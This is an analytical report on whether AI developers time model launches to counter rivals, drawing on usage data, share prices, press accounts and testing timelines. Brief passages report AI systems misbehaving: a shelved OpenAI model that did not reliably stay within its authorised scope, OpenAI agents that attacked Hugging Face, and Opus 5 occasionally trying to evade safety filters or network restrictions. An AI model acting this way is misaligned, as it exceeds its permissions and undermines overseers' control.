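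Total daily users grew around every launch, by 13.7 per cent on average, and revenue grew by 12 per cent. Downloads rose after only about half the launches. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Cohen and colleagues conclude that launches seem to enlarge the market instead of moving people between apps.

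They also warn that their figures can't show that the launches caused the growth. The market was growing anyway, and some of the 60-day windows overlap, so the same new users can count towards more than one launch. In late March 2025, for example, ChatGPT's daily users were rising by as many as 5 million a day. The period before o3's launch in mid-April includes that surge, which probably accounts for part of the 19.1 per cent growth recorded around the launch. A comparison with months that had no launch would help, but the paper doesn't make one.

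ChatGPT's growth after the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very little evidence of whether people switched. The launch coincided with a doubling of Claude's daily users, but Claude was tiny compared with ChatGPT. Even in December 2025, Claude had about 2.5 million daily users on phones, while ChatGPT had 390 million. If half of Claude's users had left ChatGPT for good, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3 per cent of its users. Claude's growth after the launch of o3 is more informative, because even a small movement to ChatGPT would have noticeably reduced Claude's user numbers.

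ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89 to about 79 per cent during the study, even though its number of users more than tripled, because rivals were attracting a growing proportion of new users. The most capable model did not always attract the most people. For example, downloads of Google's Gemini app rose by 373 per cent when Google launched Nano Banana, an image tool.

The app figures leave out businesses that buy direct access to models and build them into their own software. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied these customers in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. They found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took demand mainly from older Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini Flash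 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without any immediate fall in demand for other models.

Changing models on OpenRouter takes almost no effort, and according to Borri and colleagues, seven in ten accounts use models from at least two companies. Yet many customers kept using older models after better ones arrived, which is stronger evidence against quick switching than the app data. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented the work, suggests that testing a replacement may take more effort than it appears to, or that developers have built their products around a particular model.

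OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Borri and colleagues estimate that the site handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, and many of its customers are developers. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms in their data used only one model in any given month, and most of those using several still sent over 90 per cent of their work to one.

Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of the study had only 20 per cent of the market four months earlier. A company can therefore lose its position within a few months, even if no single launch takes many of its customers. This gives it a reason to release good models often, but not to release them on a particular day.

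### What share prices can tell us

Investors can react to a launch long before customers do. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with those after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. R1's low reported costs made investors doubt future demand for chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January. Kimi K3 was priced much closer to other leading models. Between 15 and 17 July, Moonshot's Chinese competitors fell the most, including Zhipu by 35.1 per cent and MiniMax by 17.1 per cent.

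The fall in Zhipu's share price supports the idea that rankings matter to investors. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also release open models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell by less than 2 per cent. Futures contracts linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public, fell by 5 and 1.8 per cent respectively. A company that depends on one kind of model may therefore have far more reason than a conglomerate to respond quickly to a rival.

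Taboga does not claim that Kimi K3 caused these falls. Company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran all came in the same days, and the figures are not adjusted for any of them. A 35 per cent fall is hard to attribute to general news when other Chinese technology companies' shares barely moved, but this evidence comes from only one launch.

Studies that cover more launches provide less evidence about rivals. Borri and colleagues found that shares in the companies most exposed to growth in AI use beat shares in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over a five-day window around releases by leading developers. The difference was 0.9 per cent after adjusting for standard influences on share prices. Share prices responded less to releases by other developers. Investors evidently pay more attention to the leading developers, but the exposed companies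 include retailers and other users of AI, so the result doesn't show whether a launch hurts the developer's competitors.

Counter-programming would make such studies harder to interpret. Björkegren found that long-term American bond yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones. Attributing these changes to the releases requires assuming that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves markets. A company that times a launch for its quarterly results, or for a rival's event, breaks that assumption. When two companies launch on the same day, a share price reflects the combined effect of both launches, which is hard to separate.

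### Why companies might do it anyway

None of these studies distinguishes launches close to a rival's from other launches. They suggest that new models seldom take many users from rivals right away, but a company could still gain from choosing its launch date well.

If launches do enlarge the market, companies have a reason to compete for the new users. Phone apps for AI assistants had about 500 million daily users in December 2025, so growth of 13.7 per cent would add about 68 million. A company that attracted an extra 1 per cent of those new users by launching at the right moment would gain almost 700,000. That would equal more than a quarter of Claude's phone users at the time, but a trivial share of ChatGPT's.

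Moving a launch by a day can be worthwhile even if the gain is small, because a company with a finished model loses at most a day's sales and some convenience for its staff. A 1 per cent increase in new subscriptions would justify the move, and none of the studies could detect an effect that small. Bringing a release forward by several weeks is much harder to justify, because the company would give up development time for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

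Managers may also counter-program without good evidence that it works. *Market entry timing, uncertainty and temporal agglomeration* (2010), a study of Hollywood, links the bunching of film releases to studios' uncertainty about demand, even though theory favours spacing them out. AI companies face at least as much uncertainty. An executive who believes one company will win the whole market will see every rival's launch as a threat, regardless of the user figures.

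A direct test would compare how quickly customers adopted models launched within a day of a rival's with how quickly they adopted similar models launched alone. OpenRouter's daily figures would allow this comparison for developers. But the four large American companies shared only about four launch days in 2026, so a researcher would need several more years of data. The researcher would also need a good measure of each model's strength, because companies probably choose to respond to the most important launches.

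## When did a rival's move bring a release forward?

The best-supported case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. The launch came up to 15 weeks before a date OpenAI had considered. In December 2025, OpenAI may have brought forward two more releases in response to Google, one probably by a few days and the other by about three weeks. In each case OpenAI almost certainly had the underlying model already, so its rivals affected the release date much more than the development time.

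The table lists these three releases and o3-mini, the first model OpenAI released after Altman publicly promised to speed up in response to DeepSeek.

| Release | Earlier plan | Release date | Time gained | Rival | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | March 2023, with GPT-4 | 30 November 2022 | Up to 15 weeks | Anthropic | C |
| o3-mini | Around the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | None | DeepSeek | B for Altman's promise, D for this model |
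| GPT-5.2 | Later in December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Probably days, at most 3 weeks | Google | C, but executives deny it |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Early January 2026 | 16 December 2025 | About 3 weeks | Google | C at most |

### ChatGPT

The fullest account is a Reuters article of 11 June 2026, published in The Indian Express and, in part, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Four people told Reuters that in 2022 some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" while John Schulman, a co-founder, was building a separate chat interface. At one point OpenAI considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. But in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and ordered staff to produce one fast. One of the four recalled that the team suddenly had "to ship this in two weeks".

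These people spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were preparing to sell shares and their chief executives were feuding in public, so they could easily have traced everything back to that rivalry. But The New York Times had reported much of the story in February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Its sources also described a sudden order in mid-November and an earlier plan to release GPT-4 with chatbots in early 2023. They said some executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. Later that year, The Atlantic named Anthropic as that rival. Some of the same people may have spoken to all three publications, so this is still grade C evidence, but it doesn't depend on hindsight from 2026.

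Other accounts give different reasons for the launch. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products. They changed their minds in November because those products hadn't caught on inside the company, and because tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity in AI. Stable Diffusion also came from a competitor, but Forbes was describing a growing market, which is a less urgent reason to launch than a particular rival's chatbot.

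Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT and worked on the original version, emphasises what OpenAI wanted to learn from releasing it. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of his account, volunteers spent a couple of months working on prototypes such as meeting bots and coding tools. People who tried them kept wanting to use the model for other things, so the team decided to release something open-ended. The team launched ChatGPT just before the holidays and expected to shut it down after learning from the early data.

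Turley's explanation accounts for the kind of product OpenAI released, but it explains the two-week deadline less well, because OpenAI could have collected feedback in January. OpenAI had some reason to hurry even without a rival, since the holidays were coming and the feedback would be most useful before GPT-4 was finished. The New York Times also reported that executives wanted feedback to improve GPT-4. Still, a rumour about a competitor explains the sudden order much better. OpenAI might well have released a chatbot that winter anyway, but probably not by 30 November.

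The gain of 15 weeks is an upper limit. It is the time between ChatGPT's launch and GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, but Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI had considered a March launch. OpenAI had thought about launching an assistant alongside GPT-4. Instead, ChatGPT ran on an older model, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 still came out in March. OpenAI therefore responded to Anthropic by adding an earlier, weaker release, and there is no sign that it finished its best model any sooner.

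Turley told Lenny's Newsletter that OpenAI went from deciding to ship ChatGPT to Altman's announcement in ten days. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the OpenAI Podcast that whether to go ahead was still "a real decision" the night before the launch. Liam Fedus, then OpenAI's head of post-training, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that the chatbot "couldn't even do arithmetic". OpenAI called it a "low-key research preview", which lowered expectations and made its faults easier to excuse. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise it had launched, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes.

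ChatGPT also fell short on one part of research readiness, because OpenAI lacked the computers to serve everyone who wanted to use it. Sign-ups overwhelmed its servers almost at once, and engineers took computing power from other projects, as The New York Times reported in an article quoted by New Savanna (2023). But haste was probably not the main reason for the shortage. When employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, and a million people used it within five days. Another month of preparing for 100,000 users would have left OpenAI with much the same problem.

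### The promise to "pull up some releases"

On the evening of 27 January 2025, after investors' alarm about DeepSeek-R1 had driven down American technology shares, Altman praised the model on X. He promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases", as The Hill reported. This is grade B evidence of release racing, and it is unusually direct because a chief executive publicly promised to release products sooner in response to a competitor. But he didn't name a product or give either an original or a revised release date.

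OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, as it had already planned. In December 2024 Altman had said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and on 17 January he said that the company had finalised it and would ship it in about two weeks. R1 came out on 20 January. That day, a week before the market reaction, Altman told his followers in a post quoted by Futurism that OpenAI had "some very cool stuff" for them.

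The release of the full o3 model doesn't show that Altman kept his promise either. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, since OpenAI had already unveiled it. In December Altman had said o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini, but OpenAI didn't release it until 16 April.

A better candidate is deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, which OpenAI launched on 2 February. That was a Sunday in California, an odd day for a planned launch, but it was already Monday in Tokyo, where OpenAI presented the tool. OpenAI may have brought the launch forward by days or weeks, but the evidence for this is grade D because the originally planned date is unknown.

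Altman may have meant what he wrote and brought a release forward by a few days. But he also had good reason to sound confident that evening, because investors were asking whether OpenAI had lost its lead. The promise to release products sooner was easy to make with the next one due that Friday.

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on what OpenAI released. Within days of the post, Altman said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-source AI and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In March, OpenAI announced that it would release a model whose weights anyone could download. It postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and published the gpt-oss models in August. DeepSeek seems to have helped persuade OpenAI to make the release, but the company still took another six months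 to do it.

### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it rose to the top of several rankings. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told teams to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he also paused work on the video app Sora.

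Chen later said that OpenAI had declared code reds before this one, whenever its leaders wanted staff to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Google had declared its own over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, Fortune, 2025). A code red shows that managers moved people and computers to a project, but it doesn't show whether they also moved a release date.

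The Verge reported on 5 December 2025 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later that month but had moved the date forward to 9 December because of pressure from competitors (article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital, 2025). The Verge's sources said the model was ready and called it OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3. OpenAI released it on 11 December.

If this is right, OpenAI moved the launch forward by at most 20 days, and probably far fewer. Companies seldom launch anything important between Christmas and New Year, so "later in December" most likely meant by Friday the 19th, eight days after the actual launch. A change of eight days would be closer to choosing a convenient date than to cutting a month from development.

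A report about the model's code name raises the possibility of a larger change. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) cites a story in The Information that GPT-5.2 was known inside OpenAI as "Garlic". Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic the day before the launch. VentureBeat, however, described Garlic as a separate and more fundamental project, due in early 2026. If GPT-5.2 was Garlic and the 2026 date was correct, OpenAI brought it forward by at least three weeks. But the two reports describe Garlic differently, so it is risky to combine the name from one with the date from the other.

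OpenAI's executives denied changing the date because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, said, "this specific week we talked about many months ago." These statements are grade B, and Schwarzer's contradicts the simplest reading of The Verge's report.

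Simo also told reporters that OpenAI had been building the model for many months, which is surely true but doesn't show when OpenAI planned to release it. According to Kahn, executives said that selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". OpenAI launched the model ten days after the code red began, so those customers must have had it before the code red. Gemini 3 had come out 23 days before the GPT-5.2 launch, so they may have received the model before or after Google's release. In either case, OpenAI had a model that it could release early.

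9to5Mac pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5, but was about to release GPT-5.2 within a month of GPT-5.1. That looks like hurrying, but the gap could also be short because OpenAI develops several versions at once, as Simo said in Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). When two teams work in parallel, the time between their releases is a poor measure of how long either spent on its model.

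Both accounts of the date may be partly true. OpenAI could have discussed the second week of December months earlier, let the launch slip towards Christmas, and then returned to the original week after Gemini 3 came out. Schwarzer would then be right about the original plan and The Verge's sources about the later one. An internal calendar would show whether this happened, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

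Each side had reasons to slant its account. OpenAI faced lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users and criticism for rushing models to market, so its executives would have been reluctant to admit that they had hurried this one. The anonymous sources may have wanted customers and investors to hear that an answer to Gemini was only days away. They told The Verge that the new model should close the gap with Google, which was helpful publicity for a company in trouble.

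It is even harder to establish what, if anything, OpenAI left out to make the date. Garner (2025) writes in *When Speed Beats Perfection* that some employees reportedly argued that GPT-5.2 needed more time and that managers overruled them. He doesn't say who reported this or what the employees wanted to improve. Simo denied rushing the release and said the model was safer than its predecessors on almost every measure. The same day, OpenAI said it now expected to launch an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, because it was still working on telling teenagers from adults. So OpenAI was holding back at least one product during the code red because the work on it was unfinished.

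### The image generator

OpenAI released an image generator, GPT Image 1.5, on 16 December. ForkLog, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company had planned to release it in early January, which would make the launch about three weeks early. DesignRush's *OpenAI Accelerates Image Generator Launch to Counter Google's AI Lead* reports that OpenAI brought it forward to compete with Google, whose Nano Banana Pro image tool had been a success.

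This case has had less attention than GPT-5.2, but it fits the code red better. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the order applied to ChatGPT as a product, and ordinary ChatGPT users notice an image tool. No OpenAI executive seems to have claimed that the company chose that week months in advance. When reporters asked about images on 11 December, Simo said there was nothing to announce that day "but more to come", and OpenAI released the tool five days later.

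However, neither ForkLog nor DesignRush explains where the January date came from. If it came from a single unnamed person, with no supporting document, the claim would fall to grade D. A company planning to launch in early January would also have wanted the work finished before staff left for Christmas. OpenAI could then have launched three weeks earlier by skipping the wait over the holidays, without losing much working time.

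### Google, Anthropic and others

All these cases involve OpenAI, but that doesn't show that it is the company most inclined to race, because journalists have written a great deal about its internal plans and its former employees often talk to them. The evidence about other companies mostly concerns changes of direction, where nobody has revealed an earlier release date.

Google's response to ChatGPT was probably a bigger acceleration than any of OpenAI's. New Savanna quotes a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, as well as corporate documents and recordings. The Times found that Google and other large companies already had similar technology but had held back for fear of rogue chatbots and legal trouble. Those fears mattered much less after ChatGPT. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. ChatGPT probably pushed companies such as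 Google to deploy, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group.

Google therefore looks like a strong case of release racing, because its technology was finished or nearly finished and a rival changed its managers' minds. But without an original release date for Bard, nobody can say how much earlier it came out because of ChatGPT. Google might otherwise have released a chatbot that summer, or kept it unreleased for years.

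Three people told Reuters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. This affected what Anthropic built, and perhaps how soon, but the sources didn't mention any release date that changed as a result. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Google released Gemini 3. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Google's launch "kicked off a flurry" that included Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The only evidence that Gemini 3 prompted the release of Opus 4.5 is the order of the launches, so that claim is grade D.

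Reuters found that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI pressed their advisers for information about the timing of the other company's share sale, and that some banks separated the teams working for each to prevent leaks. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later. Managers who watch a rival's share sale this closely probably watch its model launches too, though a model takes longer to prepare than the announcement of a filing.

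In an October 2023 message that Meta had to disclose in a copyright case, Ahmad Al-Dahle, then its head of generative AI, told a colleague that the company's goal had to be GPT-4 and that it needed to "win this race". This is strong evidence that a senior manager thought Meta was in a race, but he was writing about how good its models had to be and didn't mention a release date. A high target can also slow a release. The Information reported in April 2025 that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because the model fell short of the company's expectations in reasoning and mathematics.

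Other companies have also missed their target dates despite competitive pressure. Elon Musk promised xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but it came out in February 2025. That month Reuters reported, citing people familiar with DeepSeek, that the company had planned to release a successor to R1 in early May and now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek still hadn't released it by the end of May. If the company had happened to finish the model in April, the Reuters report would now look like good evidence that it had brought the release forward.

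## How long are models ready before they are released?

Recent frontier models seem to reach the public within weeks of being nearly finished, so companies have had little time to hold finished models back for a rival's launch. The longer delays mostly have other explanations, such as dangerous capabilities, failed tests, limited computing power or legal requirements. These intervals are estimates, because companies rarely publish when they finish training a model or approve it for release.

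### Dates left by testers and staff

The most common evidence that a model existed before its release is the date outside testers got access to it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these dates from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. An AI model did much of the compiling, and a person spot-checked the results. The testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research.

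The table also includes two other kinds of date, the day Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview and the day Altman said OpenAI had finalised o3-mini.

| Model | Earliest dated trace | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
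| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| o3-mini | Finalised by 17 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 14 days |
| o1-preview | METR, 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
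| GPT-4 | Search for outside testers, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |

If a tester got access 12 days before launch, the company had a testable version for at least 12 days. But testers often get an unfinished version, and the company may keep training it until shortly before launch, so the finished model may have been ready for less than 12 days.

The o3-mini figure is the most useful because Altman said publicly that the model was final. OpenAI then took two weeks to release it. If that is typical, a company could not release a model the day after finishing it.

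Mythos Preview shows why it is hard to say when a model became ready. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Staff were therefore using it while others were still improving it. The 42 days in the table include some of that development as well as any time the finished model spent waiting for release.

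GPT-4 took much longer to release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The public used GPT-4 unknowingly shortly before its launch, because Microsoft's new Bing had been running on it since February 2023.

The seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release are good evidence that readiness once mattered more than speed, at least for OpenAI's best model. OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 through the winter in which it rushed out ChatGPT. But the seven months can't be compared directly with the recent figures, most of which start when a tester got access. Recent models are also often upgrades of a predecessor that the company has already tested and knows how to serve, which should shorten the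 work regardless of competition.

### Models held back while rivals launched

At least four times, an AI company has held back an important model while competitors launched theirs. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would release every model as soon as customers would pay for it.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. It later said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began offering Claude once public models had nearly caught up. Businesses could apply for access from 14 March 2023, at least nine months after the first version was trained. Anthropic could probably have released a chatbot before ChatGPT and become much better known, so its decision to wait is strong evidence against a pure race in 2022. However, the company was small and might have struggled to serve a popular chatbot.

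Anthropic held back its chatbot, but rumours about it seem to have led Altman to order the hurried launch of ChatGPT. Holding back a model can therefore speed up a rival's release if the rival hears about the model and doesn't know when it will be released.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice, for different reasons. It had aimed to release the model in early summer 2025. In June Altman postponed it, saying that researchers had achieved something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. The model came out on 5 August. During July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Zhipu released GLM-4.5, two of the Chinese open models that Taboga lists as successors to DeepSeek-R1.

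OpenAI let those rivals release first, which is evidence against a race to be earliest. But the June delay was meant to produce a better model, and a company competing on quality has good reason to wait if an early release would compare badly. OpenAI clearly put something else ahead of competition only in the July delay, which lasted less than four weeks.

Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger case because Anthropic restricted access to its best model. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes it as the company's most capable to date. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, and was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling.

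Selected partners could use Mythos Preview to find and repair security flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The public did not get a related model, Claude Fable 5, until 9 June. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5 that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Behold Mythos!* adds that both were updates of Mythos Preview, so the public never got the April model.

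Landolt and colleagues offer a theory of why a developer might stagger access like this. In their model, an attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both get a new AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the defender still has more steps. Giving the defender the model first creates an advantage in ability that can make up for the extra steps.

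The developer then has to choose how long the head start should last. A longer one protects more software but delays public sales. Landolt and colleagues find that the developer does better with some head start than by releasing to everybody at once or to nobody. That result depends on their assumption that the developer cares about the defender's losses, which they build into its payoff. They also took their estimates of what AI can do for each side from a panel of language models, so their finding that a best length exists is more credible than any particular number of weeks.

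Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of public sales of its strongest kind of model, which is hard to explain if it was purely racing to release. It still competed by selling and upgrading its Opus models, and its 244-page system card showed customers, investors and rivals that it had a better model. That model may also have been too expensive to offer widely in April. Anthropic attributed the restriction to the risk of cyberattacks, and the partners' work on real software supports that explanation, but a shortage of computers would have led to a similar restriction.

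The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In the meantime, Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to the public, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

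This is the best evidence of the four against a pure race. OpenAI had a planned date and rivals launched around it, but OpenAI missed it because of a test result. Companies have said in advance that they would sometimes do this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt a deployment if dangerous abilities appear before the company has adequate safeguards.

The delay to OpenAI's flagship was fairly short, however. It lasted between two and a half and seven weeks, from some point in October to 17 November, and OpenAI released a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in the meantime. Releasing a flagship that exceeded its authority would also have been bad for business a few months after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have shelved the model out of concern for the public, its reputation or both, and the timing doesn't show which.

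### Products shown long before their release

Companies also announce models before users can have them. OpenAI showed videos made by Sora on 15 February 2024 and opened the product to subscribers on 9 December, 298 days later. Subscribers got Sora Turbo, a faster version than the one that had made the videos. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later.

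The o3 delay suggests that the model was not ready to serve in late January, when OpenAI had a strong reason to release it. DeepSeek had released R1 a month after the o3 announcement, and a week later Altman promised to bring releases forward. Still, for almost three months the public could use R1 but not the better model that OpenAI had already shown. OpenAI had achieved its best December results by using far more computing on each question than would have been practical for ordinary customers.

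In February, Altman said OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed this in April, and o3 came out about two weeks later. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test on which o3 had done remarkably well in December, reported that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested. So the 117 days included further development as well as indecision about what to sell.

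Companies can announce a model months before releasing it, even under competitive pressure, so announcement dates are a misleading way to judge whether they are racing to release. Users got DeepSeek's R1 86 days before OpenAI's o3, but treating o3's announcement on 20 December as its release would put OpenAI a month ahead.

### Did Anthropic keep Claude Opus 5 in reserve for Kimi K3?

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, notes in an October 2026 paper that some commentators think American companies keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and Google also introduced new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga finds this sequence consistent with the commentators' view but adds that "no public evidence confirms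 it".

The claim has three parts that are easier to judge separately: that the companies have unreleased models, that they could release one at short notice, and that they wait for a rival before doing so.

The companies certainly have unreleased models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5, which the EU requires, says that models not available on the market generated some of the training data. It adds that the company may use data from employees' work with "internal-only model versions". But this doesn't show that any of these models was ready for release, because a model that is useful for producing training data may be too slow, expensive or poorly tested to sell.

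Opus 5 itself can't have been finished long before its launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff, roughly where its general knowledge of the world ends, as May 2026. That left Anthropic eight to twelve weeks before the launch to finish training, test the model and prepare the release. Anthropic's instructions to the model, quoted by Willison (2026), are consistent with this timing because they describe events in June that its training data did not cover.

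In the EU summary, Anthropic states that it collected some of the training data as late as July and placed the model on the EU market on 23 July. If the July data went into this model, Anthropic was still training it in July, at most about three weeks before launch. The summary could instead describe continuous data collection, since it also gives July as the end of the period covered by the company's web crawler. Either way, the documents rule out a model finished in spring, but it could have been ready a week or two before launch.

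Kimi K3 can't have prompted Anthropic to build Opus 5 either. The Opus 5 system card runs to more than 190 pages and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It also includes results from monitoring the model's use inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service it should not have. Measuring a rate that low takes a great deal of use. Anthropic could hardly have done all this in the eight days after Kimi K3 appeared, so it was probably already preparing a launch for late July or August.

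Anthropic may still have chosen the exact date because of Moonshot. The motive was weaker than the headlines suggested, because Anthropic's own Fable 5 already scored higher than Kimi K3. But Anthropic did have a product to defend, because Kimi K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced, and cost 35 per cent less to run on the whole set of index tests, according to Taboga's figures.

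Coincidence is also quite likely, because large American companies launch models so often that one usually follows a Chinese release within a week or so. If the four largest had launched at random times at their 2026 rate, the chance of at least one launch in the six weekdays after Kimi K3 would have been about 65 per cent. For Anthropic alone, it would have been about 27 per cent.

### What would confirm a reserve

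If a company changed a launch date after hearing of a rival, that would prove it had held a model in reserve only if an internal record showed that it had already approved the model for release. For Opus 5, an approval before 16 July and a planned launch in August would be persuasive evidence, especially with a message that mentioned Kimi K3. An approval on 22 July would refute the claim.

Existing rules don't require companies to publish such dates. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, while the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been and will be used. Neither specifies in detail what companies must disclose about models they use internally.

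The paper proposes that companies report how their internal models are related to public ones, how far their abilities differ, and what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. It suggests publishing test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Outsiders could then see that a model with Opus 5's scores had existed since, say, early June, but not why the company had waited to release it.

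Companies would reasonably object that competitors would learn about their unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could push competitors to speed up, as the rumours about Claude apparently did in 2022. They suggest giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a delay. The delay would not matter for a study of launch timing, because a planned date is just as informative a year later.

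Researchers could meanwhile check knowledge cutoffs for indirect signs that companies hold back finished models to use against rivals. If companies do this, models released soon after a competitor's surprise launch should have older cutoffs at release than other models, because they waited longer. Researchers would have to compare models from the same company and exclude new models built on an old base, whose cutoffs are old for a different reason. They could then compare Opus 5's interval of eight to twelve weeks with what is normal for Anthropic.

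### Computers and the law

Some release dates depend on computing capacity rather than on rivals or the state of the model. Taboga reports that within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had more customers than its computers could serve and temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. A more cautious company would have launched later or started with fewer users, and an outsider might have thought the delay was strategic.

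Many people who could download Kimi K3's published weights could not use the model. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips linked together, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

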